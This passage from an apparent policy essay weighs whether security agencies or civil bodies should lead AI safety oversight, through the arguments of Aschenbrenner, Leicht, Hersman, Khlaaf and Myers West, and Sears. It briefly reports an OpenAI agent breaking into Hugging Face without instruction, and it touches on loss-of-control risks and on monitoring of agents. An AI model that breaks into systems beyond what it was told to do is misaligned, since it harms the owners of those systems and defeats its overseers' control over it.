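| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in 2025 | About 40 safety staff, outside experts | A legal right, barely tested | Fines and recalls, not yet used | Questions about incidents and control |
| METR at OpenAI | Private | Specialist researchers | Three weeks, by agreement | None | Testing how OpenAI monitors its agents |

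Knowledge of nuclear weapons is the only entry that no civil body could easily have matched. But some entries may show little only because the work is secret. The NSA could have prevented a disaster without anyone outside the government hearing of it, whereas the EU's AI Office has to explain its work in public.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case for putting national-security agencies in charge of AI in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. In his account, the AI companies could remain private and work for the government, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

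His main argument is that no private company can protect its models from theft by a determined Chinese intelligence service. That would take vetted staff, secure buildings and guarded data centres, and he expects that only the government could provide all of them. If China stole a model's weights, American safety measures would no longer matter, because China could run the model without them. This is a good argument, since security agencies specialise in guarding secrets. But none of the cases in the table tests it, because American agencies have examined models and restricted their customers without taking over the job of protecting a company's weights.

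Aschenbrenner also objects to a chief executive having something close to military power. He would rather rely on the courts, laws and elections that have long restrained armies. The Anthropic dispute gives him some support, because a federal court blocked most of the government's measures within a month. But the official chain of command had penalised the company, and an appeals court let one penalty stand. Courts and Congress can also restrain only what they know about. Aschenbrenner recognised this problem, pointing out that even the vice-president had not known about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders.

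His third argument is that competing companies will not slow down on their own. If tests of a new model's alignment look ambiguous, a company that waits three months may lose to one that doesn't, while a government in charge of both could make them wait. Two events in 2026 fit this argument: the staged release of GPT-5.6, and the administration's request that companies pause work that could help break encryption. But the government didn't own the developers in either case, and both cases concerned misuse. There is no public example of a security agency delaying a model because it might escape control.

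Aschenbrenner was "not confident" that a government project would be competent. He recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 at the start of the American bomb effort. He called his main claim a forecast, not a recommendation. The forecast has been fairly accurate, since an intelligence chief now leads the president's AI task force, though the companies have not merged. But correctly predicting who takes charge doesn't show that they will do the job well.

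### Dividing the power

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objected to such forecasts in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025). He argued that people who said security agencies would inevitably take charge were helping to bring that about, and that some had reasons to want it. Leading developers could use government ties to keep out new competitors, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who disliked regulation. He also feared that officials would dismiss outside experts as not knowing what the secret systems could do.

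By the summer of 2026, Leicht no longer thought that security agencies could be stopped from taking charge of AI safety. In *Locked Down*, he accepts that the security risks are real and that governments will act on them. He therefore wants to divide control between intelligence and civil agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators.

Leicht argues that classification tends to reinforce itself, because an intelligence agency that has classified its test results can say that nobody else knows enough to do the next test. He thinks outside evaluators could break this cycle by becoming better at testing than the NSA. He also predicted that once the NSA saw models first, it would begin to delay releases informally, for instance by taking longer over its tests. In December a journalist reported that the agency had privately held back some models,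 which fits that prediction.

METR's work at OpenAI shows that outside evaluators can do what Leicht hopes, but they still need to be invited. Civil agencies also need staff. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise, and the cuts at CISA show how much rebuilding remains. Leicht wanted Congress to pass even a modest law soon, because legislators who act after a disaster often give the president more power, as they did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. Congress has not yet passed such a law.

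*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, outlines one way shared control could work. Standards officials, nuclear laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI, including for loss of control, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the AI companies. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) also calls for independent oversight now that governments see AI as a strategic asset.

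Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, makes a narrower case for involving security agencies. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that developers need classified information about how hostile groups are trying to obtain dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might see a few ordinary-looking questions about growing a bacterium while an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group is stuck on exactly that step, and neither could recognise the danger alone. Companies and governments already share much information about cyberattacks, but Hersman finds no established channel for biological threats.

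Hersman proposes a centre for sharing this information, and she wants "more bridges — not higher walls" between the government and the companies. She called the government's handling of the June shutdown "seemingly punitive and arbitrary". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise wanted the government to have milder tools. The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the kind of bridge Hersman has in mind, and it needed no authority over Claude. Her argument is therefore a good one for involving security agencies but a weaker one for putting them in charge.

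### Khlaaf and Myers West on lowered standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute object to what they call "safety revisionism", replacing established safety engineering with vaguer ideas that make it easier to adopt AI quickly.

They assume that engineers can show a system is safe enough only after society has decided how much risk to accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can turn such a limit into a requirement for each part of a plant. The strictest level they use allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

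This premise still holds, because governments have agreed on no such limits for AI. California's law defines a catastrophe partly by the number of victims, but sets no limit on how likely one may be. The NSA's secret threshold is based on how well a model can hack, not on how much harm people will accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West then argue that AI companies and safety groups have filled the gap and used the race with China to justify taking more risk. The United States developed its nuclear safety limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry need not lower standards. Pete Hegseth's instruction that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" is a clear example of the reasoning they criticise. But it came from a defence secretary, and in the Anthropic dispute the company was the more cautious side.

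They also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". Engineers write a safety case about one system in one use, but the companies have used the term for broader claims, such as that a model will not undermine its developer's safeguards, without giving an acceptable failure rate. Similarly, trying to make a chatbot give harmful answers shows an army little about whether it can translate intercepted Arabic accurately enough to choose a target. This is a sound objection to buying military AI based on general tests, but it applies less to the British institute's tests, which assess what a stranger could do with a model, something a safety case for a targeting system would not cover.

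They also warn that company secrecy and military classification together can hide both how a system was built and how well it works in war. The Pentagon's silence about Maven's mistaken targets supports this warning.

The argument is weakest on the dangers that Khlaaf and Myers West called speculative, such as the possibility that AI systems might act autonomously or have dangerous general capabilities. A year later, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to. A safety analysis that left out such behaviour would now be incomplete.

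The critics also want the Pentagon to keep its military safety standards, and some of their objections would lose force if the department restored its independent testers and applied its own engineering rules.

### Sears on national survival and human survival

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, studied why states fail to act together against threats to all of humanity. He defended his doctoral dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023), and the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces its abstract.

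Sears distinguished between presenting a danger as a threat to humanity, which gives rival governments a reason to restrain themselves together, and presenting it as a threat to the nation, which gives each a reason to get ahead. He compared the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. He concluded that joint action fails when the great powers fear each other more than the shared danger. This is more likely when the balance of power is unstable, or when leaders or influential groups at home favour the national view.

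Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, critics thought he had treated China as the main threat rather than superintelligence itself, and had dismissed a pause in development with hardly any argument. He hoped that America could build a lead and then use some of it to work on safety. The critics doubted that a government would slow down once it believed it was in a race. The Manhattan Project, for instance, continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb.

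President Trump's decision to postpone Executive Order 14409 to protect America's lead over China fits Sears' theory well. The government's request that American companies pause encryption work fits less well, because it came despite the rivalry.

Sears's theory also needs proof that the national view caused the failures he describes. If his definition of failure includes failing to deal with a threat, their bad outcomes are not evidence of that. The history of biological weapons gives reason to doubt it. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 after a National Security Council review requested by his defence secretary. Officials concluded that the weapons had little military value and that other countries could copy them cheaply. National interest favoured restraint here, although the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing the treaty banning such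 weapons.

### Four ways safety can come second

The subordination objection covers four different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

**Narrower scope** means the agency in charge looks only at dangers it recognises as security threats. The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, and the remits of the British and American institutes no longer include some social concerns. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, argues that the British renaming left affected people with fewer ways to challenge decisions. But loss of control has received more attention than critics feared. British research on it grew, and the Super Intelligence Force has to report on it. Ministers or legislators can also correct a narrow scope fairly easily by rewriting the mandate.

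**Secrecy** has done more visible damage. The White House withheld even an unclassified framework, and officials told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing. But a security mandate doesn't automatically lead to secrecy. The British institute has such a mandate and still publishes its results, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates its accountability as adequate.

**Speed as a goal** is mostly a problem at the Pentagon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that measuring how many AI systems an organisation has fielded, or how fast, encourages it to use them before anyone understands how they fail. Hegseth's monthly reports on speed create that incentive. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also promised security staff the best models "without delay". Ondrejka's *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026)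 welcomed that commitment.

People who work in national security seem more cautious than these orders. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable, and the group leaned towards safety over speed. They disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Still, the results make it hard to blame the Pentagon's haste on a shared belief among security professionals. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute behind the survey, describe a gap between what practitioners think and what their institutions do.

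**Loyalty to national advantage** is the hardest problem to identify from outside. Suppose the NSA learns that a model has found a flaw in a common operating system and says nothing for a month. Outsiders could not tell whether it was giving the manufacturer time to fix the flaw or using the flaw to spy on China. The clearest public examples come from elsewhere in the government: the White House's request to keep models from British testers, and the Commerce Department centre's orders on American dominance of standards. Moving AI safety to a civil office would not remove this motive if the president shared it.

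### Other explanations for the record

Much of the evidence comes from one American administration. Under President Biden, security agencies had to send test results to the civil institute, and the government used a defence law to collect safety reports. The same kinds of agencies behaved differently under different instructions. Those who favour putting security agencies in charge can therefore blame Trump for many of the failures, but they have to accept that the arrangement gave little protection against a president with other priorities.

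Governments have also turned away from AI safety without any security agency taking charge. Kraus notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) that France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. France had proposed such rules about 18 months earlier. In between, the French AI company Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, lobbied for lighter rules. But the Pentagon is not the only defence body to favour speed. NATO's 2025 plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months accepted some risk in order to move faster.

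Hostility between the administration and Anthropic distorts the evidence further. The supply-chain-risk designation, the letter that took down two models, the NNSA's stop-work orders and the removal of Collin Burns from the Commerce Department's centre all involved the company or someone who had worked there. Without these cases, there would be much less evidence that officials abuse their power to compel. The evidence of secrecy and haste would be about the same, because the unpublished framework and the cuts to weapons testing had little to do with Anthropic.

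AI also became much more dangerous during the period. In 2026 the administration moved towards testing models before release, which Lawfare describes as the apparent end of an era when people saw such testing as an obstacle to rapid progress. Security agencies gained access to more models, but so did METR and the EU's AI Office. Alarm about the models could explain all of these gains, regardless of who was in charge of AI safety.

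Finally, the cases are few, and they overlap. Several involve the same officials, the same companies and even the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the seven rows in the table amount to fewer than seven independent tests. It would help to see how a security agency performs in a democracy with different politics, or how a well-funded American civil office with legal powers would have handled the same models.

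### Agreement with rivals

Ozone policy depended on cooperation between countries that distrusted each other. The Soviet Union and East Germany joined the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, and each could publish its chemical production without revealing much of military value.

Putting security agencies in charge could make a similar agreement on AI harder. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to release any model above a certain level of hacking ability. They would need a common test, but the American benchmark is classified, and showing it to China could reveal which attacks American agencies can detect. A civilian office could more easily offer a test that both sides were allowed to see.

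Replacing the NSA with a civil office would not resolve governments' disagreements about what AI safety means. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that the United States, the EU and China use similar words about AI safety but mean different things by them. The EU sorts uses of AI by risk before companies can sell them, while China ties AI security to social stability, control of information and technological independence. Two governments could therefore sign the same statement on "safe" AI and disagree about whether a censored chatbot complied with it.

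An agreement would also have to bind armed forces, and an environment ministry can't promise what its country's army will do. Security officials have helped to negotiate and verify arms treaties for decades. Kraus notes that President Biden and President Xi of China agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. So rivals can agree on AI even when they treat it as a national-security matter, although that agreement included no way to verify it.

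Aschenbrenner proposes an agreement modelled on the nuclear treaties. America and its allies would build superintelligence first, then share its peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own projects and accepted safety rules. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons of this kind are leading AI policy astray. The plan would reward countries for complying, as ozone policy did when richer countries paid poorer ones. But the Montreal Protocol required the United States to give up CFCs too, whereas this plan would require China to accept that America kept the technology it was asking others to abandon.
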